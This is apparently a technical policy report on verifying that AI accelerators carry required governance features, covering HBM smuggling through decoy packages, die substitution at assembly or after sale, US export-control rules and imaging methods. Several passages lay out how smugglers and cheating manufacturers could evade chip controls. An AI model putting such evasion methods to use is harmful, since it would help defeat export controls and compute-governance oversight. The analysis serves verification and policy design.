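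If that is right, the mixture matters more to a verifier than the smuggling does. Each foundry has its own design rules, so a company that wants the same processor from two foundries needs two layouts and two sets of masks. Huawei would then have been using physically different dies to do the same job in packages sold under one product name. This was not evasion of a governance feature, because neither die lacked anything that a rule required and Huawei had not promised anyone a particular foundry. But it would mean that a company can make hundreds of thousands of units with two interchangeable versions of its main die, and that outsiders may have to open packages to tell them apart.

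### Memory recovered from other packages

In April 2025 SemiAnalysis made a different allegation, about memory, which ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* reprints. US rules banned exports of HBM to China on its own, but allowed HBM attached to a processor if the processor was slow enough. According to SemiAnalysis, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, was sending HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese contract chip designer. It said Faraday had the packaging contractor SPIL put the memory next to a cheap logic die, then shipped the result to China, where buyers could melt the solder and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis also suspected that the assemblers used weak solder with a low melting point to make removal easy, but presented this as its opinion.

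Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times* that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering", according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the trade through CoAsia and Faraday had stopped, partly because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. In February 2026, the online magazine AI Frontiers also wrote that the problem appeared to be contained, according to TechRadar.

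The allegation resurfaced in November 2026, involving different people, in The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which drew on interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know Huawei's supply chain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that one smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages travel to Hong Kong as processors. Couriers then carry them into mainland China, where workshops heat them, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. A Shenzhen broker said that a stack of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

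Both memory companies told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. TechRadar notes that the account depends heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. It is therefore evidence that some workshops can recover working stacks, contrary to what Faraday's president said, but it does not establish how many they recover or ruin.

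Recovered memory is a problem for a verifier even if nobody has altered it. The stack is genuine, so its manufacturer could confirm making it, but the production records would link it to a different package, built for a different customer. An inspector who relied on those records would have an accurate history of the stack only up to its first assembly.

### How ordinary multi-sourcing provides cover

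Finding different memory stacks in two units of the same accelerator is usually not suspicious. Accelerator companies buy HBM from more than one manufacturer because supplies are short and a single supplier could delay production, and standard interfaces make this possible. Suppliers also change during a product's life. In early 2026 there was speculation that Nvidia would exclude Micron from its HBM4 suppliers. TrendForce's *Micron Dismisses Sidelined Rumors, Confirms HBM4 Shipping a Quarter Early* (2026) reports that Micron's finance chief called this inaccurate and said the company was already producing HBM4 in volume and shipping it to customers. An outsider would have had only such statements to determine whose memory should be in a given unit.

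The two 910C samples TechInsights examined had memory from different manufacturers, and Huawei presumably intended both versions. Memory supplied under Huawei's more recent arrangements would be even harder to trace. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Han calculates that six to eight stacks at the smugglers' price would cost a customer $24,000 to $32,000 per package. If customers do supply their own memory, the assembler will receive stacks from many buyers, each with its own chain of brokers, and may know little about any of them.

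A brand name may not identify the memory's manufacturer either. Huawei announced plans for "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, the Chinese memory company CXMT might make most of it, or Huawei might make it with partners. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that by late November 2026 Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, although no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume.

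Logic dies vary too. The first version of a complex die usually has errors, so chip companies release corrected revisions, often while older ones are still in stock. Some revisions alter most of the masks, but many change only a few layers of wiring, which is enough to disconnect a governance feature.

The number of legitimate combinations rises quickly as suppliers and revisions are added. Suppose an accelerator has three approved memory suppliers, each with two revisions of its stack, along with three revisions of the compute die and two of the I/O die. Even if every package uses only one kind of each part, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 legitimate versions of the product. If assemblers can mix revisions within a package, there are many more. A verifier who examines ten units and finds ten slightly different packages can't tell from the differences alone whether something is wrong.

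A verifier could ask the manufacturer for a list of every approved revision and audit each one for the feature. The list may legitimately include revisions without the feature, so the verifier also needs to know which revisions went into each unit. A treaty could simplify this by limiting the number of approved revisions, though that would somewhat restrict the manufacturer's freedom to fix faults and switch suppliers.

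### Before bonding

Someone can substitute a die before it reaches the bonding machine, during assembly, or after the accelerator has been sold. These three routes differ greatly in cost and in how many units they could affect.

Substituting a part before bonding takes the least packaging skill. The foundry makes a second version of the die, or someone keeps a stock of an older one, and the wrong wafers enter the assembler's supply. The assembler need not know. It can also unknowingly use a memory stack with a different base die, because the stack arrives sealed. If the Sophgo account is correct, TSMC did not know what its dies were for, although it made them. A foundry can recognise a layout, but it has to rely on its customer to say where the dies will go.

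Old dies can be stockpiled and used in new accelerators after their production ends. TSMC says that in 2024 it stopped producing the type of die found in the 910C samples, yet these dies were turning up in new accelerators a year later. Patel and colleagues call Huawei's stock a "die bank" and think it sustained most of the company's output in 2024 and 2025. They describe a similar rush to stockpile memory. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month, out of a total of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Including stacks from other sources, China accumulated about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at roughly eight stacks per package.

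A rule requiring a governance feature would create the same incentive. Between the rule's announcement and its effective date, a company could legally have a foundry make large numbers of the old die. It could later use them in packages that are supposed to contain the new one. Dies keep well in dry storage, and a few thousand wafers take up little room. A verifier would therefore want to count the dies that already exist when the rule takes effect, as well as those made afterwards.

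### During assembly

At assembly, the operator has both versions available and puts the wrong one in the package. The bonding machine picks dies from the positions its software specifies, so the machine and its work look normal. Assemblers may also ask few questions about an order. If The Information's sources for the HBM allegations are right, packaging firms in several countries made decoy packages that joined expensive memory to processors with no commercial use, because a customer ordered them.

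Package assembly is the best point for a cheat to substitute dies in many units. The assembler tests the finished packages and discards the failures as usual, and the substitute costs no more to attach than the declared die. But the cheat needs either the cooperation of whoever controls the assembly line or control of the documents that specify which dies to use. A verifier who can see the line's records might also notice that it used fewer approved dies than it should have.

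### After sale

Repair shops routinely take a whole package off a circuit board and solder on another. An owner could have this done to put an unapproved package on an approved board, so the board's serial number is poor evidence of what is in the package. Replacing one die inside a finished accelerator is much harder, and the difficulty depends on how the die is attached.

Solder microbumps inside the package melt when heated, but the resin around them sets permanently and does not melt. Neighbouring parts sit a fraction of a millimetre away on the same interposer, so their solder can melt too. Because the silicon is thin and the layers expand at different rates, each additional heating can cause warping. Han writes that heating a memory stack too fast, or keeping it hot for too long, can deform or crack it.

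Replacement may be harder than the smuggling reports suggest. A workshop that recovers memory throws the processor away, so only the stack has to survive. When a stack is replaced in a working accelerator, the interposer, the logic dies and all the other stacks have to survive too, and thousands of tiny new joints have to carry signals at full speed. If SemiAnalysis was right about the solder, the decoy packages may also have been built to be taken apart, which no manufacturer of genuine accelerators has a reason to do.

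Substitution is more likely to fail when the governance feature is in several parts. Suppose a workshop could replace one soldered part successfully nine times out of ten, which is probably generous. If the feature were in the base dies of eight memory stacks, the workshop would replace all eight successfully in only 43 per cent of accelerators (0.9⁸), and each failure could cost it an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. A state might accept these losses for a few hundred accelerators, but for tens of thousands it would do better to corrupt the assembly line.

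Hybrid bonding leaves little chance of replacing a die after assembly. When the two surfaces first touch, the oxide layers hold together only weakly, and an assembler who notices a misalignment can sometimes separate them and try again. Heating then forms strong chemical bonds across the whole surface. The joint has no solder to melt, and its copper melts at 1,085 degrees Celsius, far above what the circuits could survive. Pulling the dies apart is likely to break the silicon rather than the joint, and even a clean separation would leave surfaces too rough to bond again without polishing. A well-equipped laboratory could in principle grind one die away completely and prepare the other for a new one, but it would need much the same equipment as the original factory and would be working on a thinned die already in a package.

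This helps a verifier because a hybrid-bonded pair that was correct when it left the bonding machine will almost certainly still be correct years later. It is a reason to put the feature in a die that is hybrid-bonded to the compute dies it governs, as the I/O dies of the MI300X are. But the protection covers only that joint. Only microbumps attach the bonded block to the interposer, so a workshop could in principle replace the whole block, though it would need one without the feature from a factory capable of hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonding also does not protect against a wrong die bonded in at the start, which would be just as hard to replace.

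### What a functional test would reveal

Every accelerator goes through a functional test before sale, and data centres run their own tests when it arrives. The tester starts the accelerator, writes to the memory and reads it back, runs calculations with known answers, and measures speed and power. These tests catch substitutes that perform badly.

| Substituted part | Likely result in a normal functional test |
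|---|---|
| Memory with the wrong interface | Fails, because the processor cannot establish a connection |
| Memory with less capacity | Fails when the tester uses addresses that do not exist |
| Slower memory | Errors at full speed, or bandwidth below the specification |
| Compute die with too few working units | Throughput below the specification |
| Equivalent memory from another approved supplier | Passes |
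| Equivalent logic die from another foundry | Passes if it meets the same speed and power limits |
| Compatible die without the governance feature | Passes, unless the test uses the feature or the other dies need it |

Only the last of these matters, and the test does not detect it because the substitute does everything a customer pays for. The substitute might even perform slightly better, since no metering or checking slows it down. Reading the part's identity helps only a little. An HBM stack, for example, has a register that gives the manufacturer, the capacity and a serial number, but whoever makes a different base die can store the expected values in it.

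Factories also run structural tests, which come closer to examining the circuits themselves. The tester loads a pattern of ones and zeros into the die's storage elements, runs the clock briefly and compares the contents with what the design predicts. A die with a block of circuitry missing would often give a different result. But the designer writes the patterns, and would need a separate set for the second version of the die anyway, to find defective copies. A pass shows only that the die matches the patterns in the tester, which could be for either version. To check the die against the audited design, a verifier would have to generate patterns from that design and watch the test. This would probably have to happen at the factory, since designers commonly lock test access before sale to protect keys and other secrets.

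If the compute dies depend on a feature in the I/O die, an ordinary functional test becomes far more informative, because a package with the wrong I/O die will fail it. A cheater would then need altered compute dies as well, which in an MI300X means replacing eight more dies and paying for another set of masks.

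## Checking dies before bonding and tracking them through assembly

A die is easiest to inspect while it is still part of its wafer. Its surface is exposed, hundreds of copies from the same masks surround it, and the foundry already has machines that probe and photograph every copy. After bonding, the surface faces another die or the interposer, and an inspector usually has to destroy something to see it. To know which version of a die is in each package, a verifier would therefore do best to identify the version on the wafer, then track the die through assembly. Tracking is harder because it depends on records, most of which the assembler writes.

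### What an inspector can record on the wafer

The compute die of the MI300X covers about 115 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 550, all made from the same masks. An inspector could take one, strip it layer by layer and compare it with the audited design. This would destroy about 0.2 per cent of the wafer. But a lithography tool's exposure field has room for several dies of this size, and the mask can give them different layouts, so the inspector would need a die from each position in the field. With six positions, that comes to about 1 per cent of the wafer.

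Stripping and imaging a leading-edge die takes too long to do for every wafer, so the verifier also needs records that take less effort to collect and that link the remaining wafers to the ones it has examined.

| Record | What it ties the die to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lot number, wafer number, row and column | A mask set and a production date | The die itself has no trace of it after leaving the wafer |
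| Identifier in fuses | The wafer record, even from inside a finished package | Whoever runs the tester chooses the number |
| Wafer-level test results | The die's own speed, leakage current and faulty memory rows | Someone could alter the file later |
| Images | The pattern of the top wiring and the outlines of large blocks | Most wiring layers stay hidden |

Manufacturers burn a die's lot number and wafer coordinates into fuses mainly to trace faults. If an accelerator fails in a data centre, an engineer can read the identifier and look up how neighbouring dies on the wafer have performed. This works well when nobody has a reason to lie, but a cheater with unprogrammed dies could give them the numbers of approved ones, and the copying would be discovered only if someone noticed the same number twice.

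Test results are harder to imitate. The memory arrays on a large die usually have a few faulty rows, which the tester replaces with spares, and the pattern of repairs differs from die to die. A substitute die has faults in different places, so it would probably not work with the approved die's list of repairs. However, the verifier needs to receive the results before the die leaves the foundry, because anyone who can edit them afterwards can make them match the substitute.

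Foundries photograph wafers to find defects, usually by comparing each die with its neighbours. That comparison would not reveal a second version of the die, because all the dies on its wafer would look alike. A verifier would have to compare the images with those of an audited die. Ordinary light shows only the bonding pads and the top layers of wiring. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera behind the wafer can distinguish larger circuit blocks, but not individual transistors on a leading-edge process. The newest processes also put power wiring on the back of the wafer, which blocks the infrared view.

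Such an image is more useful for some features than for others. It would probably be obvious if a designer had left a whole interlock out of an I/O die. At a density of 130 million transistors per square millimetre, one of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks would be about 18 micrometres across, which is large enough to see but hard to distinguish from the surrounding logic. A change to a single buried wiring layer would not show.

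HBM stacks reach the assembler sealed, so an inspector would have to examine their base dies earlier, at the foundry that makes them or at the memory manufacturer's plant. If a feature were in both the I/O dies and the base dies, the verifier would need access to at least two companies' production before assembly began.

### Following a die into a package

Suppose an inspector has approved one wafer of compute dies and one of I/O dies. The assembler thins both, then cuts up the compute wafer on a sheet of adhesive film stretched across a metal frame. The dies keep their relative positions on the film, and a barcode on the frame replaces the wafer number. The bonding machine picks up a compute die, places it on an I/O die, and logs the position each die had on its wafer. Later the assembler attaches the memory, cuts the assembly into units, and gives each unit a unique code. At final test,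 the tester can read the fused identifiers of the dies it can reach and compare them with the bonding log.

Each of these steps converts one position into another, and a mistake in any of them affects everything that follows. If the software reads a wafer map upside down, for example, nearly every die gets the wrong history. Assemblers guard against this with reference marks, and the fused identifiers would usually expose the error at final test. Deliberate substitution is harder to catch, because someone could put an approved frame's barcode on a frame of unapproved dies with copied identifiers in their fuses, and the record would still be complete and consistent.

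The record is most likely to have gaps where one assembly contractor (OSAT) receives parts from several suppliers. It might receive logic dies from TSMC, memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, and a security chiplet from a fourth company. Each supplier has its own numbering and file formats and may treat detailed test results as a trade secret, so the contractor may receive little more than a list of working dies. It may get a single serial number for a memory stack of thirteen dies, while the history of the base die stays in the memory manufacturer's files.

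Only the assembly contractor knows which of these parts ended up together, so only it can write the full record of a package. It also has the best opportunity to substitute a die. If TSMC does the assembly itself, fewer parts change hands, but the verifier depends on TSMC for both the dies and the record. A foundry's own records also can't show where its dies go after they reach the customer, as the TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators illustrate.

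A verifier can reduce this dependence by having each supplier send it a signed list of die identifiers before shipping. The assembler would then report which identifiers went into which package. Suppose a foundry ships 100,000 approved I/O dies and the assembler reports 24,000 packages with four each. The other 4,000 dies should be in stock or among the scrap. If the assembler secretly built 1,000 of those packages with unapproved dies, it would have another 4,000 approved dies to explain. It could sell them, hide them or write them off as failures, so the verifier would have to count the scrap as carefully as the finished packages.

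This makes small-scale cheating inconvenient, but it does not show that a particular package contains the dies on its list, because the assembler's own tester reads the identifiers and the assembler reports the result. Verifying the package's contents requires someone independent to be present when the dies go into the machine.

### Observers in the factory

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the fullest proposal for such a presence in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their technical report on flexHEG. They describe how an international body, its member states or both could oversee production, particularly of the guarantee processors that check workloads. Where feasible, the factory would lock its equipment to the approved design, and a representative of the body would have to authorise any other design. Each guarantee processor would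 go to a randomly chosen test facility for automated tests run by someone other than its manufacturer.

Aarne and Petrie propose that cameras and resident staff watch every production facility, with perhaps one person from each major bloc present at any time. Employees would undergo background checks for connections to intelligence agencies, and devices would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging. A random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, would undergo extensive testing. Devices would be assigned to customers at random as far as possible, so that a producer could not direct altered ones to a favoured buyer.

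Random routing is meant to defeat a cheat who has corrupted one test site. If there are four sites and each die is routed separately, the chance that ten altered dies would all go to the corrupted site is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If all ten are on a single wafer that is shipped whole, the chance is one in four. Random routing would work well for a separate security chiplet, which the foundry can cut from its wafer and ship individually. It would work less well for I/O dies like those in the MI300X if they stay together as a wafer until after bonding.

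Independent testers also have to be able to recognise the feature. This is fairly simple for a guarantee processor with a published design, since they can exercise all its functions. If the feature is part of an I/O or compute die, they would need confidential design information, or at least a way to trigger the feature and watch how the rest of the die responds.

Resident observers at an assembly plant could seal frames of approved dies, check the seals at the bonding machine and remove a few dies at random just before bonding, which cameras and records can't do. The observers couldn't recognise a wrong die by eye, but these steps would connect the wafer inspection to the finished package. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week would take only about five people from each bloc. The companies would probably object more to the loss of secrecy than to the cost, because advanced packaging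 methods are valuable and the observers would include citizens of rival states.

Tamper-evident packaging has a narrower purpose. An intact seal is evidence that nobody opened the box in transit. It doesn't show that the right dies were packed, so its value depends on how well the dies were inspected before sealing.

Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to defeat several largely independent layers: the observers at the factory, the random draw, the testing and the final sample. They conclude that even imperfect oversight would probably make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. That seems reasonable for the guarantee processors they mainly have in mind, but they have no trial to support it. To test the oversight, they would pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat it. They would also publish its procedures, because the most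 likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

The same report proposes a registry of chips, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random inspections of each. Failed devices would have to go to a trustworthy site for destruction, which would help with the scrap problem. A census would cover AI chips made before the agreement. It would also have to include unpackaged dies and loose memory stacks to deal with stockpiled parts.

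### What US export rules already ask about a package

No government yet runs oversight of this kind for AI chips, but US export controls require some companies to report what is inside a package. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls for the Commerce Department, needs to know whether a chip is powerful enough to require a licence, and foundries often cannot tell. In an interim rule on foundries' due diligence, BIS (2025) explained that a customer could order a die just below the size that would raise suspicion, then hire a packaging contractor to build it into a product that exceeds the performance limit. Under previous guidance, more than 50 billion transistors combined with HBM was a warning sign, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limit.

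The rule has applied since 31 January 2025 and puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If a foundry or packaging contractor wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The company has three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorised", and states that the chip's performance is below the limits.
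- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging contractor on BIS's approved list packages the die and makes the same attestation.

The attestation's limit in 2026 is 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text does not mention 2028. The original lists had 33 designers, including Nvidia and AMD, and 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor.

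BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the rule, sets out in full how to estimate the number of transistors in a package. The company multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the die's manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results. At 130 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 26 billion, which is under the limit, but a package with two of them counts as 52 billion, which is over it. BIS acknowledges that this method can give a figure well above the true number. In borderline cases, the company may instead use design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

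BIS chose these measures because companies can check them. A foundry knows its own process, and it can learn the total for a package from the packager. But the transistor count is almost useless for verifying a governance feature. The area method gives two dies of equal size on the same process the same count, even if only one contains a licensing circuit. The count also leaves out logic dies made on older processes with flat transistors. A security chiplet might well be one of these, in which case removing it would not change the total.

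The packager's attestation doesn't cover leading accelerators. It is meant to show that a package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 208 billion. The designer of such a product declares it as a controlled chip and applies for a licence where one is needed. The rule therefore doesn't give BIS a list of the dies inside the accelerators that a governance rule would cover.

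The reliability of an attestation also depends on the company making it. BIS put the first 24 packagers on its list after reviewing public and other information available to the government. Companies that apply to join must agree to keep records and allow visits by US officials, but the rule does not require an inspector to examine the packages that an attestation covers. Foundries must separately report to BIS every quarter how many presumed or actual data-centre chips they have sold to each authorised designer. BIS gave foundries this duty because there are few of them. The rule does not require matching reports from packagers, so BIS cannot routinely compare the number of dies sold with the number assembled.

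### What is in force in late 2026

The due diligence rule is still in force, with changes. It originally treated any designer based in Taiwan or certain partner countries as authorised if it had no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country and gave its foundry the information BIS wanted. After 13 April 2026, such a designer would also have had to apply for a place on the approved list, and its authorised status would have ended 180 days after it applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026, giving companies longer to apply and the bureau longer to process the applications, so the easier condition still applied at the beginning of December.

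BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, made a larger change. It gives designers in places that now need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Lee (2026) reports in the Korean-language *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that attestations from foundries and packagers no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country of concern such as China or Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the route for approved or authorised designers. According to Lee, the aim is to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces that each fall below the transistor limit.

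The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. It amended but did not repeal the separate due diligence rule, also from January 2025. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* confirmed that the due diligence rule was still in effect in mid-2026.

Industry's objections concern confidentiality and lost business more than the accuracy of the attestations. Companies had asked BIS for clearer guidance on how to tell whether a chip exceeds the limits, and BIS set the fixed transistor counts partly in response. A more thorough check would use the design file, but BIS says a foundry's contract with its customer may forbid the foundry to analyse it. A law requiring foundries to look for a governance feature could conflict with the same contracts unless it overrode them.

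Critics object that the November change shuts out legitimate customers. Lee reports concern that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korea's packaging companies, because small designers without approved status had been the main users of the packagers' attestations. Six of the 24 listed packagers are Korean. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) expects major consequences for a broad range of industries and suggests that companies consider commenting before the 19 January 2027 deadline. In Congress, the complaint has been too little enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce the rule on chipmakers' due diligence.

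### Counting memory stacks

US rules on HBM come closer to tracking parts through assembly. The December 2024 controls include an exception for less advanced memory being shipped to a packaging site, and BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out the conditions. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country, and its ultimate parent cannot be in Macau or an embargoed country. It must ship the memory directly to the packaging site and may not sell it through distributors. If the memory is going to China, the designer of the finished product must buy it directly.

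The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. If the site is headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, and has no ultimate parent in an embargoed country, it only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Taiwan is on the list, so the lighter condition covers TSMC and ASE. Any other site must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks in them before sending them on. BIS (2024) explained that this lets the exporter confirm that nobody has diverted the memory.

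The exporter must confirm that the number returned matches the number sent. Only a gap greater than 1 per cent is a "red flag", which the exporter must resolve before it delivers the packages or ships more memory to the same designer or site. It has to report to BIS only if it cannot resolve the gap, and must do so within 60 days of finding it. The report must include the quantities sent and returned, the companies involved, and what the exporter has done to find an explanation.

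If an exporter sends a million stacks, a shortfall of 10,000 is exactly 1 per cent and raises no red flag. That is enough memory for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. The text sets no period for the comparison, so an exporter that looked only at yearly totals could overlook one shipment missing a tenth of its stacks.

Some tolerance is hard to avoid because assembly ruins some parts. If 2 per cent of packages fail after the assembler has attached the memory, the finished products will be missing 20,000 of the million stacks, and the exporter will have a red flag to resolve even though nobody has stolen anything. Scrap is the natural explanation, but a thief could give the same one. To distinguish scrap from theft, the exporter would have to collect the failed packages and count their stacks too.

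Even an exact count would not be enough for a governance feature in the base die, because a packaging site could replace a thousand approved stacks with a thousand others and still return the right number. The exporter would need to check each stack's identity, but the exception requires only a count.

The exception also does not cover the memory in today's leading accelerators. It applies only to stacks with a bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of about 110 square millimetres would have to stay below roughly 360 gigabytes a second, and each stack in the MI300X delivers about 660. The finished package must also fall below the performance limits for controlled chips, which the smugglers' decoy packages would easily do because their processors are weak. The exception appears to be still in force, since the November 2026 rule removed several licence exceptions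 from the AI Diffusion Rule and this one predates the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Independent testing before export to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar or weaker chips. One condition is that a third-party laboratory must review every shipment of finished accelerators, with testing, before it leaves the United States.

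The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no ownership or financial stake in any party to the transaction beyond its fee. It may test a representative sample of each batch instead of every chip, and it chooses the sample itself, which prevents the exporter from setting aside good units for testing. It must confirm that the chips' computing performance, memory bandwidth, connection speed to other chips and amount of memory in the package are no higher than the exporter declared. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time.

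These are functional tests, so a compatible die or memory stack without the governance feature would pass them. Unlike the packagers' attestations, though, they are done by an independent organisation that physically has the hardware, on a sample that the seller did not pick. If a governance feature responded to a test command, the same laboratories could check for the response before each shipment. That would show that the feature worked in the sampled units, but not that their compute dies depended on it.

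## Imaging a finished package without opening it

A verifier who could not watch the assembly, or does not trust the assembler's records, can examine only the finished package. Taking packages apart destroys them, so a verifier can do it only to a sample. Imaging could in principle cover every unit, because the accelerator still works afterwards.

How much an image reveals depends mainly on its resolution, the size of the smallest detail it can separate. Counting dies that sit side by side takes a resolution of a few tenths of a millimetre, and matching a die's outline takes perhaps ten micrometres. Recognising a circuit takes far finer resolution. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) puts the spacing of the finest wires in cutting-edge processors at tens of nanometres, and the methods that reach this level have so far worked only on silicon samples much smaller than a die.

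| Method | Resolution | Preparation | Counts dies? | Matches outlines? | Recognises circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic microscopy | Tens of micrometres | Water bath | Side by side, yes; in stacks, poorly | Uppermost dies | No |
| Laboratory X-ray tomography | About 0.7 to 35 micrometres | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infrared imaging | 1 to 2 micrometres | Bare silicon on top | Uppermost dies only | Uppermost dies only | Large blocks only |
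| Laboratory nano-tomography | 75 to 80 nanometres | Die thinned to about 12 micrometres | No, the view is too small | No | Yes, on older processes |
| Synchrotron imaging | 4 to 50 nanometres | Die out of its package, usually thinned or cut | No, the view is too small | No | Yes, in tiny areas |

### Ultrasound

An acoustic microscope sends short pulses of ultrasound through water into the package and records the echoes. Sound reflects at the boundary between two materials if they differ in acoustic impedance, Z, which is density multiplied by the speed of sound. The reflected share of the energy is ((Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁))², which is about 30 per cent between silicon and a typical packaging resin and almost 100 per cent between silicon and air. Cracks and unfilled gaps therefore produce strong echoes, and manufacturers use the method mainly to find them.

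Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres a second, so a 100-megahertz pulse has a wavelength of 84 micrometres inside a die. Higher frequencies give finer detail, but the package absorbs them sooner. An inspector can map a whole package in minutes at a resolution of tens of micrometres, enough to find the edges of the uppermost dies.

Counting the dies in a memory stack is harder. Sound takes about 9.5 nanoseconds to cross a 40-micrometre die and return. A two-cycle pulse at 200 megahertz lasts 10 nanoseconds, so echoes from neighbouring layers overlap. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) cites work on sharpening acoustic images with neural networks, which may reduce this blurring. Sharpening will not reveal the circuits, whose finest wires are about a thousand times smaller than the wavelength.

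### X-ray tomography in the laboratory

An X-ray computed tomography (CT) scanner takes images of a package from many angles, and a computer works out how strongly each point inside absorbs the rays. Solder and copper absorb far more than silicon, so they appear clearly while the dies around them are faint. Huang (2023) notes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that an ordinary X-ray image can show the size of a die but little about the pattern of its transistors.

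Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned an Nvidia Tesla P100, a 2.5D accelerator from 2016. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, the images showed the solder bumps, microbumps and through-silicon vias, but did not resolve the wiring layers inside the interposer, just below the microbumps. The largest solder bumps tend to distort such images because they filter out lower-energy X-rays, which causes errors in the calculation that produces the image. Yahyaei and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a feature should be two or three times as large as the resolution, or about 2 micrometres for this scan.

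Such detail is difficult to get from a whole package. A wide package has to sit far enough from the X-ray source to turn without hitting it. In a simulation of factory inspection, Yahyaei and colleagues put the package 15 centimetres from a source spot 10 micrometres wide, and the detector 35 centimetres beyond the package. At these distances, the width of the spot blurs details in the package by 10 × 35/50, or 7 micrometres.

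The detector's pixel count is a second limit. If a detector 2,000 pixels wide images a 70-millimetre package in one scan, each pixel covers 35 micrometres, so the inspector can count the chiplets but cannot distinguish individual microbumps. At 0.7 micrometres per pixel, the same detector covers only 1.4 millimetres, and a die of 800 square millimetres would need about 400 scans. At an hour each, the scans would take about 17 days.

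Laminography makes wide, flat objects easier to scan because the package turns about a tilted axis, so its edges never swing towards the source. Dreier and Hållstedt, who work in the X-ray industry, recommend it because high-resolution scans with ordinary CT typically require cutting out a small sample. Quantum Design Europe, a distributor, advertises a Sigray laboratory laminography machine with a resolution of 350 nanometres and room for a 300-millimetre wafer. That resolution is near the limit of what a verifier can buy. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, put the resolution of commercial machines at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, and see no great options for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres in a factory's own laboratory.

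Even so, CT can expose several kinds of substitution. The rows of microbumps inside a memory stack show how many dies it has. If an assembler left out a chiplet or replaced it with blank silicon, the electrical joints at that spot would probably be missing. CT could perhaps also tell memory suppliers apart, since they can place the vias inside their stacks differently. But a compatible logic die without the governance feature would pass CT inspection if its outline matched the approved die's, because its bumps are in the same places.

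### Infrared light through the back of a die

Silicon turns from opaque to transparent between wavelengths of about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, just beyond visible light. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect a little light at these wavelengths. Huang, a hardware designer, built a cheap inspection tool called IRIS by removing the infrared-blocking filter from a digital camera and lighting the backs of chips with 1,070-nanometre LEDs. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal closest to the transistors and returns to the camera.

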